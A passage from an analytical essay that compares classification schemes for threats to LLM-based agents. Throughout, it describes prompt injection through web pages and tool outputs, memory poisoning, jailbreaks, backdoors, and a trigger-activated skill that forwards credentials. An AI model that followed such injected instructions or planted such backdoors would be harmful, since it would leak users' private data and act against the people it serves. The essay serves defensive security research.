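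|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Inputs | A small change that preserves an input's meaning makes the model misjudge it | Security or safety |
| Goal hijacking | Inputs | The model pursues an attacker's aim | Security or safety |
| Prompt leakage | Inputs | An attacker obtains the agent's hidden instructions | Privacy |
| Model extraction | Inputs | An attacker copies the model's parameters or abilities by querying it | Privacy, at a stretch |
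| Jailbreaking | Inputs | The model produces content that its developers tried to rule out | Security or safety, or ethics |
| Hallucination | Model | The model contradicts the facts, the user or itself | Security or safety |
| Memorization | Model | The model reproduces its training data | Privacy |
| Bias | Model | The model favours particular groups | Ethics |
| Backdoor | Combined | A trigger sets off an action that an attacker chose in advance | Security or safety |
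| Privacy leakage | Combined | Private data from training or from the agent's context gets out | Privacy |

Gan and colleagues illustrate the three impacts with adversarial examples, prompt leakage and bias. The other seven entries in the last column come from applying their definitions to the effects they describe, and two are debatable. A jailbreak that obtains advice on laundering money should count as a security or safety problem, because the developers don't want that output, yet Gan and colleagues call the result of jailbreaking "unethical output". Stolen parameters are a trade secret, not private information. They fit under privacy only because prompt leakage, which also harms the owner's intellectual property, is there too.

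The table has no obvious class for an agent stuck in an endless series of searches, because none of the three impacts covers availability. Gan and colleagues do mention that a backdoor can exhaust an agent's resources.

The survey makes surprisingly little use of the impact column. Its chapters follow the three sources, and neither its overview of individual papers nor its case-study tables record whether a threat affects security, privacy or ethics.

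### Six features of agents

A threat to a chatbot can get worse, or occasionally less serious, when the model becomes part of an agent. Gan and colleagues therefore name six features of agents and mark which ones researchers have linked to each threat.

| Feature | Meaning | Threats marked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model as controller | A language model makes the decisions | 10 |
| Multimodal input and output | The agent handles images or sound as well as text | 7 |
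| Multi-source inputs | The prompt combines text from the user, the developer, memory and the environment | 5 |
| Multi-round interaction | A task takes several exchanges | 3 |
| Memory | The agent stores and retrieves information, including from external databases | 4 |
| Tool use | The agent calls other software | 4 |

Goal hijacking is the only threat with all six marks. Attackers have hijacked models by placing instructions in images, forging chat logs and contaminating a database that the model consults. Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark for injected instructions that reach an agent through its tools, and GPT-4 was vulnerable in nearly a quarter of the cases.

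A mark shows only that someone has studied the combination, and the feature doesn't necessarily make the threat worse. Hallucination has a mark for memory, for example, because looking facts up can reduce hallucination. A missing mark isn't very informative either. Privacy leakage has none for multi-source inputs, although Gan and colleagues name that feature as one of three that matter in their chapter on privacy leakage.

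Much of the 2024 table describes threats that agents inherit from language models. Model extraction and memorization, for example, are marked only for the controller, so they aren't specific to agents. Baek and colleagues later selected studies more strictly, excluding work on generic jailbreaks, model extraction and training-data poisoning unless the attack exploited, affected or was tested through something only an agent has, such as persistent memory.

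### A worked case: WebGPT

Gan and colleagues apply the scheme to four agents, starting with WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained further to search the web through Bing and to quote and summarize what it finds. They find that WebGPT has all six features, although it reads and writes only text. For each threat, they ask whether a feature makes WebGPT more or less vulnerable than a language model on its own.

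| Source | Threat | What changes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Goal hijacking | Websites can now attack the model, as well as users | Higher |
| Inputs | Model extraction | Attackers can't query the model directly | Lower |
| Model | Hallucination | Search supplies current and relevant facts | Lower |
| Combined | Backdoor | An insider could corrupt the extra training data, and a web page could contain the trigger | Higher |
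| Combined | Privacy leakage | The extra training may add private data, and search can find more | Higher |

The entry on model extraction shows why the features are useful. Carlini and colleagues had recovered the last layer of a commercial model by sending it random prompts, a method that depends on varied answers. WebGPT would probably respond to many random prompts with much the same apology for finding nothing, which would give the attacker less information. An attempt to copy the model's programming ability would fail because WebGPT's answers summarize web pages. Shahriar and colleagues have since labelled threats as inherited unchanged from the model, amplified by the agent, or possible only in an agent, but none of these labels fits a threat that the agent weakens.

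Gan and colleagues reason from WebGPT's design without testing the attacks, and some of their reasoning is doubtful. They judge that multi-round interaction makes little difference to goal hijacking because web pages only provide information passively. But they also say an attacker can steer the agent to a page prepared in advance, so an attacker with several pages could presumably spread an attack over several steps. Their chapter on hallucination, citing the original WebGPT paper, mentions that retrieved material can be wrong and lead to new false statements, but the case study omits this danger.

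The other three agents show how much the same ten threats vary with an agent's design. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, calls GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, so it lacks the protection against model extraction. PReP navigates Beijing and Shanghai by landmarks, and an attacker could hijack it by sticking a printed instruction on a landmark. ChatDev is a team of agents that write software and test it on a real system, where a hijacked agent could run malicious code.

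According to the ChatDev case study, conversations between the agents reduce hallucination by producing more detailed requirements, but they can also amplify small mistakes. Gan and colleagues concede that the net effect is hard to determine because hallucination has no mathematical definition.

### Whether input and model cover everything

The case for having just three sources rests on a fact about language models. Write $x$ for everything the model reads and $\theta$ for the model. The output $y$ is a random draw from a distribution that depends on those two things:

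$$y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

If an agent makes a bad decision, the reason must therefore lie in $x$, $\theta$ or both. Gan and colleagues conclude that their table can cover existing threats and extend to future ones, including those that cross modules or stages.

This is hard to dispute for a single output. Gan and colleagues count errors in drawing $y$ from the distribution among the causes of hallucination, under model flaws, which answers the possible objection that the settings for this step also matter.

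An agent does more than produce an output, however. A tool $T$ carries out the request in a world whose current state is $s$, and the result $o$ joins the next input:

$$o = T(y, s), \qquad x' = x \oplus o$$

Harm can arise in $T$ even when $y$ was the right decision. Suppose that the input is harmless and the office assistant correctly adds a meeting to the user's calendar, but the calendar plugin secretly sends a copy of the whole calendar to the plugin's maker. Published work on malicious tools mostly concerns a different kind of attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes tool servers that steal data by hiding instructions in the descriptions of their tools. Those instructions fit the 2024 table easily because the model reads them.

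Gan and colleagues could best reply that their definitions concern what the model produces. Their framework counts tools among the agent's external entities, and whatever a tool returns becomes an input. This covers a tool that returns false information, but not one that steals and then accurately reports success. The argument shows only that input and model cover every cause of a bad decision, not that they cover every threat to an agent.

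The equation also describes a single call to the model, but a threat may develop over several calls. Suppose the assistant invents a booking deadline and saves it as a note, then reads the note a week later and tells the user to hurry. The source is a model flaw in the first session but the input in the second, when the model accurately repeats a note it wrote itself. Gan and colleagues would presumably trace the error to its first appearance and call it hallucination. That is reasonable, but it requires a rule about where to start, which they don't give.

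Gan and colleagues' definitions are also narrower than the equation. Logically, "input, model or both" covers every case, but they define problematic inputs as the work of attackers and model flaws as requiring benign inputs. When the assistant copies an old deadline from an outdated hotel page, no attacker designed the input, and a model that reports a page accurately isn't obviously defective. Gan and colleagues classify mistakes of this kind as hallucination. Dropping the attacker from the definition of problematic inputs would be simpler.

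### What "combined" means

The table lists jailbreaking under inputs, but by the survey's own definitions it seems to belong under combined threats, where attackers design inputs to exploit the model's vulnerabilities. Gan and colleagues define jailbreaking as "exploiting vulnerabilities in LLMs" and name insufficient safety training as its usual primary cause.

Adversarial examples raise the same difficulty. For an input $x$ that the model $g$ would correctly label $o$, Gan and colleagues look for the change that alters the meaning least while still causing an error:

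$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{SemDis}(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta^*) \neq o$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and $\mathrm{SemDis}$ measures the difference in meaning. The definition of an adversarial example includes the model because a change that causes an error in one model may have no effect on another.

An investigator could try to separate the sources by asking whether a harmless input would have prevented the incident, and whether a more reliable model would have. Only a more reliable model would have prevented a hallucinated deadline, while either change would have prevented a jailbreak. Most attacks are like the jailbreak in this respect, so the test would move nearly everything in the input category to "combined". The main exceptions would be inputs that no model could reasonably recognize as harmful, such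 as a perfect forgery.

Gan and colleagues write that attackers in the input category "cannot modify the model", so a better reading of "source" may be *what the attacker tampered with*. A jailbreaker tampers only with the input, while someone who uses a backdoor has usually corrupted the training before supplying the trigger. This rule is clear, and an investigator could apply it without deciding how good a model ought to be.

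But it would require several changes to the table. An attacker who extracts private training data with carefully chosen prompts has not modified the model either, yet the table classifies privacy leakage as a combined threat. Gan and colleagues also include some jailbreaks that alter the model's parameters or its settings for choosing words, although their definition of problematic inputs excludes such changes.

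Attacks that poison databases are the hardest to classify. Gan and colleagues discuss one under goal hijacking, an input threat, and two more, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, under backdoors, a combined threat, even though these two also corrupt stored text and do not alter the model. AgentPoison does resemble a backdoor because it relies on a trigger that causes the agent to retrieve the planted entry. PoisonedRAG works only if the system retrieves the planted text and the text then leads the model to the attacker's answer. Goal hijacking through a database must meet much the same conditions.

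### A threat named after its impact

The list of threats includes "privacy leakage", which is a result, alongside methods such as jailbreaking. Pairing it with the impact column adds no information, since a privacy leak always affects privacy.

Privacy leakage also overlaps with memorization. Gan and colleagues call the extraction of training data a direct result of memorization, so one leaked email address could belong to either threat. To handle this overlap, they cover conceptual work on why models retain data in the section on memorization, and attacks and defences in the section on privacy leakage. In the latter, they distinguish leaks from the training data from leaks from the context, meaning whatever the agent has been reading. The chapter is well organised if "privacy leakage" is taken to mean "extraction of private data".

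The shorthand fails when a model leaks information that nobody was trying to extract. Gan and colleagues write that models can leak information inadvertently as well as under attack. They report a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time, and ChatGPT 57% of the time, in contexts where a person would have withheld it. If the person asking had no bad intentions, such a leak is a model flaw.

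### Whom to distrust and where to defend

Gan and colleagues argue that classifying threats by their sources gets closer to the essence of a threat than classifying them by module or stage. Goal hijacking, for instance, works through the model's input no matter where it starts. This describes the mechanism correctly, but the person responsible for an agent also needs to know whom to distrust.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, separates three situations that the 2024 table would partly merge. In the first, a well-meaning user doesn't realise that an instruction is dangerous, and the agent should spot the danger. In the second, the user intends harm, and the agent should refuse. In the third, the user and the instruction are harmless, but an adversary has added a passage to the content the agent reads, chosen to maximise the chance that the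 agent does what the adversary wants. This splits Gan and colleagues' $x$ into the user's instruction and the content the agent reads. The distinction matters because refusing the user is right when the instruction is malicious, but unhelpful when only the added passage is.

A list of actors keeps still more of this information. *MATRA* (2026) models the threats to one deployment of the agent OpenClaw and selects four sources:

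| Source in *MATRA* | Route or cause | Source in the 2024 table |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Support email | Problematic inputs |
| Competitor | Email or poisoned web pages | Problematic inputs |
| Opportunistic outsider | Web pages the agent comes across | Problematic inputs |
| Accident | For example, a hallucination that corrupts database records | Model flaw |

A company could verify its customers' identities, but it can't do that for everyone who publishes a web page.

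Gan and colleagues could fairly reply that their scheme covers the channel under "multi-source inputs". In their WebGPT table, they list both the user and a website as possible attackers. They also describe defences that depend on knowing where text came from, such as marking outside data or training a model to give some instructions priority over others. Readers can find this information by using the features along with the table, but not from the source column alone.

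Location returns when they discuss how to stop backdoors. They criticize existing defences for protecting individual components and suggest a coordinated set:

- **Input module:** purify inputs of every kind, including images.
- **Decision module:** clean the training data and remove backdoors from the model.
- **External entities:** verify tool calls, filter feedback from the environment and inspect memory.
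- **Output module:** verify the final response.

These are the four modules of Gan and colleagues' own framework. Because the framework arranges defences by module, their table can't replace a classification by location for someone who has to build those defences. Explaining threats by source is still consistent with this arrangement, and Gan and colleagues never claim that an engineer can tell from the source alone where to put a filter.

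Chu makes a similar objection to recent surveys in general. Categories based on the type of attack use one label, "adversarial inputs", for both a mathematically optimised disturbance of a model's internal representations and a poisoned document in memory. The first is fixed in the model and the second through memory management. The label "problematic inputs" is at least as broad.

### The poisoned-page case in the table

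The table describes this case briefly and fairly accurately, with one source and two impacts. The source is a problematic input, because the stranger wrote the hotel page but never touched the model, and the threat is goal hijacking. The false note and the unwanted email affect security, because the assistant did something its user didn't want. The leaked budget affects privacy.

The attack could also fit other entries. If AgentPoison is a backdoor, then perhaps this attack is too, since the planted note does nothing until a later request causes the assistant to retrieve it. The budget leak is also a leak from the agent's context, which Gan and colleagues discuss under privacy leakage. Backdoors and privacy leakage are both classed as combined threats, so the source assigned to the case could depend on which precedent an investigator follows. If "source" were read as what the attacker tampered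 with, the source would be inputs.

The table's main advantage over sorting by location is stability. The incident involved five modules and could arguably be filed under most of them. In the table, its source would be the same if the instructions had arrived by email or in a shared document. The source also stays the same across sessions, because the note is an input in the second session just as the page was in the first. A researcher studying how readily models obey text from strangers can collect all these incidents under one heading.

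The company that runs the assistant loses more information. The classification "problematic input, security and privacy" leaves out the memory and the email tool, where the company could have stopped the attack. It also leaves out that a week passed and that the user was innocent. The six features restore some of this information. If an investigator added "multi-source inputs, memory, tool use" to the record, a reader would know which parts of the agent to examine, but not what happened in each.

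### Criticism and later use

Published criticism of the table is brief. Xu and colleagues call the classification "innovative but still macro" and say it doesn't sufficiently address threats from interaction. Gan and colleagues cover some of these threats, including Morris II and a jailbreak that spreads from agent to agent. They classify them under inputs because each infected message is an input to the next agent, but they have no category for the spread itself.

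Xu and colleagues also sort threats by source, but they change the sources. Their endogenous threats roughly match Gan's model flaws. Their exogenous threats include both jailbreaks and backdoors, which Gan and colleagues separate, and this avoids the argument about what "combined" means. Their third category, interaction, adds the one thing they found missing but also introduces overlaps.

In a survey of agents and cybersecurity, Lazer and colleagues call the 2024 work a "useful threat taxonomy" but organise the survey around the tasks of attackers and defenders. Like Xu and colleagues, they acknowledge the table but do not use it to classify threats.

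Gan and colleagues revised the scheme for the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*. The new version still classifies threats by source and impact, but it follows the impacts across the software lifecycle and explicitly includes places where attacks cross modules and stages, such as memory management and tool-call handling. It now bases the six features on how information and control flow through an agent. These changes restore some of the detail about location that the original table lost.

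*A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) goes back to classifying threats by location. It divides them into attacks on an agent's external interactions, on its internal reasoning and memory, and on collaboration between agents. A single attack may cross several of these surfaces, so the survey classifies each attack by its "initial or dominant compromise point". In the poisoned-page case, the initial point is the web page, an external interaction, but the dominant one is arguably the memory, which is internal. An investigator could therefore still put the attack in either category.

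## Schemes with more axes and several labels

An attack's initial point of compromise can differ from its dominant one, so a single label for both will sometimes mislead. Three schemes from 2026 record more about each threat. AgentDoG has three axes and assigns one label on each. Baek and colleagues use four axes and allow any number of labels on each. Lin and colleagues use a grid of modules and lifecycle stages, in which one attack can occupy several cells.

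### AgentDoG's three axes

AgentDoG is a family of guard models from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The models read an agent's whole trajectory and judge whether any step was unsafe, and some versions also name the kind of risk. In *AgentDoG*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) object to flat lists that mix sources, such as prompt injection, with unauthorised access. Their introduction calls unauthorised access a real-world harm, but their next section calls it a way that a risk shows up in an agent's behaviour. The second description seems better, since any harm comes after the access. Their taxonomy gives behaviour its own axis, between source and harm.

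| Axis | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source (8) | Where does the risk come from? | User: malicious request or jailbreak, direct prompt injection. Environment: indirect prompt injection, unreliable information. Tools: poisoned description, malicious tool, corrupted output. Agent: internal failures |
| Failure mode (11) | How does the agent go wrong? | Behaviour: unconfirmed or over-privileged action, flawed planning, improper tool use, insecure interaction, departure from procedure, wasteful execution. Output: offensive content, instructions for illegal acts, malicious code, unauthorised disclosure, inaccurate information |
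| Real-world harm (10) | What damage results? | Privacy, financial, security, physical, psychological, reputational, societal, public services, fairness, functional |

This gives 8 × 11 × 10 = 880 possible combinations. The accompanying datasets split improper tool use into four failure modes: giving a tool the wrong parameters, choosing a malicious tool, using a harmless tool where it is inappropriate, and trusting a tool's output too readily. They therefore have 14 failure modes instead of 11, and 1,120 possible combinations.

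The list of sources fills two gaps in Gan and colleagues' table. A hotel page with an accidentally outdated booking deadline counts as unreliable information, a category that doesn't require an attacker. A calendar plugin that secretly copies the user's calendar counts as a malicious tool, even if the model made no mistake.

The middle axis separates incidents that have the same source and impact. Suppose hidden text on a web page costs a company money. The assistant may have paid an invoice without asking, run a malicious file, or reported a false price that someone relied on. An approval step would have stopped the payment, a sandbox might have contained the file, and a second price source could have exposed the error. An engineer who knows only the source and the harm can't tell which safeguard to build.

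Failure modes are also informative when nobody attacks the agent. In one of *AgentDoG*'s examples, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name, assumes the user means a colleague and sends the money. The failure mode is clearly an unconfirmed action, and asking the user which contact they meant would have prevented it. The source is harder to name because the categories for user input cover malicious requests and injected instructions but not vague requests, so it would have to be an internal failure.

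The failure mode may be the most useful label for someone repairing the agent, but it is hard to identify. AgentDoG's own models labeled it correctly far less often than they did the source of the risk.

### Distinct questions, correlated answers

Liu and colleagues describe the three axes as orthogonal and write that separating them eliminates overlapping labels. If "orthogonal" means that the axes ask different questions, this is mostly right. A stronger meaning is that the answers are statistically independent, so that the failure mode $m$ gives no information about the harm $h$:

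$$P(h \mid m) = P(h)$$

The taxonomy's definitions make this implausible. The failure mode "unauthorised information disclosure" means revealing sensitive, private or confidential information without permission, and the harm "privacy and confidentiality" includes the unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information. Once an investigator has chosen this failure mode, the harm is nearly settled. The exceptions are copyrighted material and business data, which the failure mode also covers, and where the main harm could be financial. Malicious code similarly suggests security harm, and offensive content suggests psychological harm.

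The figure of 880 therefore exaggerates how much information the labels provide. If all ten harms were equally likely, the harm label would provide about 3.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. But if 95% of disclosures led to privacy harm and the other nine harms shared the remainder equally, the harm label would add less than half a bit for a disclosure.

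Correlation between the axes doesn't justify merging them. Doctors record both height and weight, although the two are correlated. A company would probably like to know which failures tend to cause which harms, and it can find out only if it records failures and harms separately.

AgentDoG's data can't answer that question, however, because the incidents are synthetic. For each one, the software draws a source, a failure mode and a harm independently, then writes a task and a trajectory to fit. Quality checks discard about 48% of the results, some because they don't match their labels. How often two labels occur together in the remaining data depends on how the software draws labels and which results the checks discard, not on how often agents fail that way in practice.

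Using separate axes also doesn't stop the categories within an axis from overlapping. In one labelled example, a user asks an agent to find the most active member of a workplace group and send them congratulations. The output of a screenshot tool contains hidden commands, which the agent at first refuses to follow, but it later sends screenshots to an unverified number. The official source label is indirect prompt injection, which includes instructions in screenshots, but "corrupted tool output" fits just as well because it includes hidden instructions returned by a tool. The official harm label is functional, meaning that the agent failed to do its job properly, but privacy harm seems at least as good a label because the agent sent workplace screenshots to a stranger.

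*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses the same taxonomy, provides a rule for such cases. The source is the earliest factor that introduced the unsafe condition, the failure mode is the dominant unsafe behaviour, and the harm is the principal consequence. If several labels remain plausible, the annotator picks the one most central to the main causal chain. This improves on the 2024 schemes, which had no rule for choosing a location. An annotator can often check in a log which factor came first, but still has to judge which behaviour is dominant and which consequence is principal.

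### Baek and colleagues' four-part record

A set of answers with exactly one entry for each question is what Bishop and Bailey wanted from a taxonomy. Baek and colleagues drop that requirement. They describe a threat with four sets of labels:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

| Part | What it records | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$, surfaces | Parts of the system that the threat affects | Goal and state; reasoning and planning; memory and knowledge; action and tools; policy and logic; infrastructure; supply chain; governance and oversight |
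| $\mathcal{B}$, boundaries | Interfaces where information or authority passes between parties with different levels of trust | Human–agent; agent–agent; agent–tool or service; agent–environment; interfaces with infrastructure, supply chain and governance |
| $\mathcal{P}$, properties | Security properties that the threat violates | Integrity of goals, of state and knowledge, of actions and authorization, and of interaction and trust; oversight and accountability; confidentiality; availability; physical safety |
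| $\mathcal{A}$, architectures | Arrangements of agents in which researchers have tested the threat | Single agent; hierarchy; pipeline; collaborating peers; changing network; unclassified group |

The last part shows whether the reviewed studies tested an attack on single agents or groups. If an attack has only a single-agent label, none of those studies tried it on a group, and a group may be just as vulnerable.

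Baek and colleagues improve on the usual three properties by dividing integrity into four. Moia and colleagues had put more than half of their 52 threats under integrity, which made the label rather uninformative. In Baek and colleagues' scheme, an agent can violate integrity by pursuing the wrong goal, believing something false, exceeding its authority, or trusting the wrong party. A jailbreak violates the integrity of goals and of actions, whether or not it alters a file.

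The record doesn't include intention, and the only harm to people among its properties is physical danger. It also covers only security threats, so an assistant that makes up a booking deadline with no attacker involved doesn't fit any of the 32 threat families that Baek and colleagues classify.

Giving an entry several labels can mean two things in this scheme. When Baek and colleagues classify a single tested attack, all the labels apply to it, but when they classify a family of attacks, each label applies to at least some of its members. Memory poisoning, for example, is labeled with both the agent–environment and agent–tool boundaries, but a particular attack may cross only one. Baek and colleagues warn that the labels in a row need not occur together. A reader who misses the warning could easily mistake a threat with two possible entry points for one that has to pass through both.

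When a scheme allows several labels, its users must also decide when to add one. All 15 families in the "functional threats" group have exactly one surface, whereas 10 of the 11 in the group on interaction and trust have two. Memory poisoning has only "memory and knowledge", even though Baek and colleagues explain that poisoned memory can alter an agent's plans and lead it to use privileged tools. They seem to have labelled where the compromise first takes hold, which is sensible, but it means they still chose a main location when their scheme didn't require one.

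The families overlap. Token theft, in which an attacker steals the credentials an agent uses to access other services, appears under both "credential/authority abuse" and "isolation/credential compromise". So the four-part record matters more than the family names, although it doesn't show the order in which an attack crossed boundaries or violated properties.

### Modules crossed with lifecycle stages

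Lin and colleagues study self-evolving agents, which change their own models, memories, tools or designs without a person approving each change. To qualify, an agent must use some signal of what works to guide its changes, and must keep those changes across sessions. An assistant that only adds every conversation to a file does not count.

The rows of the grid are five modules. "Brain" is the language model. "Cognitive resource" covers memory, prompts and worked examples. "Execution" covers tools and skills, and "self-design" covers the agent's workflow and the code that modifies it. "Collective" covers groups of agents that learn from one another. The columns are five lifecycle stages, shown here with threats to two of the modules.

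| Lifecycle stage | What happens | Threat to memory | Threat to tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Developers set up the initial agent | Poisoned starting documents | Excessive permissions |
| Propose | The agent generates possible changes | An attacker gets the agent to write a false memory | The agent adopts a malicious tool |
| Evaluate | The agent scores the changes | Safety reminders lose out to memories that help finish tasks | Tools that perform safety checks lose out because they are slower |
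| Commit | The agent makes changes permanent | Later versions inherit a false memory | Harmless tools combine into a dangerous set |
| Serve | The agent works for users and gathers feedback | Attackers extract private memories | A tool's output contains hidden instructions |

These columns are the stages of a change to the agent, from its proposal to its use, whereas perceiving, planning and acting are the stages of a single task. Crossing the columns with modules encourages researchers to examine all 25 combinations, including those with no well-known published attack. Lin and colleagues judge that 17 of the combinations have no effective defence, 7 have insufficient defences and 1 has a partial defence.

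In Lin and colleagues' catalogue, each attack has exactly one module and one stage, although it may have several objectives or require several kinds of access. They split an attack that spans several modules or stages into separate entries, so it has no single record. For example, they list writing a poisoned memory under "propose" and a later agent's inheritance of that memory under "commit", and cite the same two studies for both. AgentPoison, an attack on an agent's memory or knowledge base, appears as evidence for entries at the bootstrap, propose and evaluate stages.

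Lin and colleagues reconnect the entries that their grid separates. A diagram shows memory poisoning as a path from writing to retrieval, influence and inheritance. Notes mark some interactions between modules. For example, a malicious system prompt belongs to the cognitive resources, but the survey discusses it under "brain" because it can bias the data on which the model trains itself. Lin and colleagues also describe seven effects that span several cells, such as "generational accumulation", in which small losses of safety add up over many rounds of change. These connections let a reader follow an attack across the grid, but someone who reads only the catalogue might miss them and count one attack three times.

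Their experiments show why the grid can still be worth the effort. They ran 40 attack scenarios on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-5. Hermes has a background process that turns past interactions into new skills without a security scan, and all 40 attacks left something lasting in the agent through that process. Hermes's scanner, which checks skills that users install in the ordinary way, blocked only one of the 40. OpenClaw held all 40 for the user's approval.

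In one scenario, a document with hidden instructions leads Hermes to write a skill that works normally until a trigger makes it forward credentials. According to Lin and colleagues, OpenClaw would store the same content as a memory entry, which can bias later answers but can't run code. Both outcomes belong to the "propose" stage, but the skill is in the execution row and the memory entry is in the cognitive resource row. The label "indirect prompt injection" would be correct for both but wouldn't distinguish them.

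Counting occupied cells is less reliable. Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that Hermes's design activates 3.5 times as many cells as OpenClaw's (seven versus two), but in their conclusion that it activates twice as many (four versus two). Presumably the two counts use different rules for when a cell is active, which matters a lot if the number is meant to measure how exposed an agent is.

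### The poisoned-page case in all three schemes

The office assistant probably isn't a self-evolving agent, because it doesn't use a signal of success to choose what it saves. The grid's cells for memory and tools still describe what happened to it.

| Scheme | Classification of the poisoned-page case |
|---|---|
| *AgentDoG* | Source: indirect prompt injection. Failure mode: improper tool use. Harm: privacy and confidentiality |
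| Baek and colleagues | Surfaces: reasoning and planning, memory and knowledge, action and tools. Boundaries: agent–environment, agent–tool. Properties: confidentiality and all four kinds of integrity. Architecture: single agent |
| Lin and colleagues | Cognitive resource at propose, commit and serve; execution at serve |

AgentDoG's classification is the easiest to read, and it explains in three phrases how a web page led to a leak. The taxonomy reserves "unauthorised disclosure" for text that does harm without a tool, so that failure mode does not apply here, although its name seems to fit, because the assistant used its email tool. Labelling the failure an unconfirmed action would also be reasonable, since the assistant never asked the user whether to send the file.

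The answer also leaves out the false note, because none of AgentDoG's categories covers memory. This becomes a serious problem if a guard reads each session separately. In the second session, it would see a private file going to the wrong person but no web page. The closest source category might then be unreliable information or an internal failure, so the guard would assign the same attack a different source depending on how much of the log it received.

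Baek and colleagues' record includes the memory and shows that the attack violated more than confidentiality. Baek and colleagues use a very similar example, in which a malicious document affects an agent's reasoning, persists in memory and eventually triggers an unauthorised action. But the record doesn't link its labels, so a reader can't tell whether the memory or the email tool was responsible for the loss of confidentiality, or whether the attack came in through the environment and left through a tool or the other way round.

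The grid is the most helpful scheme for deciding when to intervene. The assistant could have checked the note before saving it, before making it permanent or when retrieving it. The cell for the email shows another opportunity to intervene. The "evaluate" cell is empty because the assistant never assessed whether the note was true or useful, and that gap is a clue to what went wrong. The four cells don't record that the budget leaked, so an investigator would have to add confidentiality from the catalogue's separate list of objectives.

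### One label or several

Allowing several labels avoids a choice that is often artificial. Investigators who disagree about whether the poisoned-page case is memory poisoning or an unauthorised tool call can select both surfaces in Baek and colleagues' record. The record is also more useful to defenders, because someone who maintains the memory software can find every incident that involved it, even when the most dramatic event happened elsewhere.

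Missing information is harder to fix than extra information. A team that records three affected surfaces can still choose one for a chart later. If it records only "tools", it has to go back to the logs to find out whether memory was also involved, and those logs may no longer exist.

The first drawback of allowing several labels per incident is that the category totals no longer add up to the number of incidents. Suppose a company has 20 incidents and labels 15 of them "memory" and 12 "tools". Between 7 and 12 incidents involved both, but nobody can work out the exact number from the totals. Publishing the individual records would solve this, but companies are often reluctant to publish records of security incidents.

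Comparing organisations is harder still, because one team may label every part of an agent that an attack touched while another labels only the parts that failed. Nearly every attack on an agent touches the model's reasoning, so the first team could give almost all its incidents the reasoning label. It would then appear to have a worse problem with reasoning than the second, even if the two teams differed only in how they labelled incidents.

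Having more labels can also make investigators' records less likely to agree. Baek and colleagues' surfaces, boundaries and properties amount to 23 possible labels, and an investigator has to accept or reject each one. If two investigators agreed on each label 95% of the time, independently of the other labels, their complete records would match only about 31% of the time ($0.95^{23} \approx 0.31$). With three single choices and the same rate of agreement on each, the records would match about 86% of the time. This comparison makes the longer record look a little worse than it is, because choosing one category from eight is harder than answering yes or no, and two records that differ in one label out of 23 are still very similar. Anyone measuring agreement has to decide how much credit to give a near match.

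For a benchmark, these drawbacks may be decisive. Li and colleagues write that a single primary label on each axis keeps comparisons between categories stable. A program can mark each answer right or wrong, and the designers can balance the number of test cases in each category. Keeping the same three questions also helps when the agents change. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends the taxonomy to two further settings but keeps the common framework. Single labels can still be wrong, and in a full audit of ATBench, reviewers made 165 corrections to its detailed labels.

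A scheme can allow one label on some axes and several on others. One label works well where a clear rule picks out one answer, such as the channel through which harmful content first arrived. Several labels make more sense for violated properties and harms, because an incident can have more than one of each. With several labels, the annotators in AgentDoG's screenshot example could have recorded both the failed task and the loss of privacy. Lin and colleagues' catalogue already mixes the two policies, with one module and one stage per entry but as many objectives as necessary.

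People who need totals could also mark one label on each axis as primary and the rest as secondary. Landwehr and colleagues did something similar in 1994, when they gave two of their 50 flaws a secondary label. Marking a primary label would preserve most of the detail and still let the totals add up, if everyone used the same rule to choose it. Li and colleagues' rule for sources, which is to choose the earliest factor, would be a good candidate. But to apply it to one of Baek and colleagues' records, an investigator would have to return to the log, because the record doesn't show which boundary the attack crossed first.

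## Recording the order of events

Suppose the hidden text on the hotel page had gotten the assistant, in the first session, to email the budget file to the outsider immediately and then save a false note that the user had approved the email. This faster version has the same labels in Baek and colleagues' record as the original poisoned-page case, and the same three labels in AgentDoG.

The best defence does change. In the original case, a check on what goes into memory would have prevented the leak, and the company also had a week in which someone could have found the note and deleted it. In the fast version the file has gone before the assistant writes anything to memory, so the same check would catch only the cover-up. The labels form a set, and a set has no order:

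$$(\text{page}, \text{note}, \text{email}) \neq (\text{page}, \text{email}, \text{note}), \qquad \{\text{page}, \text{note}, \text{email}\} = \{\text{page}, \text{email}, \text{note}\}$$

A company with thirty incidents labelled "memory, tools, confidentiality" therefore can't work out how many of them a memory check would have stopped.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their record links attributes without encoding "their temporal order or causal sequence". They discuss persistence and spread separately, where a study reports them. Leaving out the order matters little for their aim of mapping which kinds of attack researchers have tested, but it is a bigger problem for someone choosing a defence.

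One event can precede another without causing it. Between saving the note and leaking the budget, the assistant may have booked six meetings, none of which caused the leak. Timestamps in a log are enough to show the order of events, but establishing the cause takes judgement or an experiment, such as rerunning the second session without the note.

### The attack sequence of 1998

Howard and Longstaff's taxonomy describes an attack as a sequence of seven steps. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target, which produces an unauthorised result that serves the attacker's objective. Describing the poisoned-page case requires going through the sequence twice, once for each session.

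| Step | Categories | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Hackers, spies, terrorists, corporate raiders, professional criminals, vandals, voyeurs | Perhaps a corporate raider | The same |
| Tool | Physical attack, information exchange, user command, script or program, autonomous agent, toolkit, distributed tool, data tap | Hidden text (roughly a script) | The false note |
| Vulnerability | Design, implementation, configuration | Design | Design |
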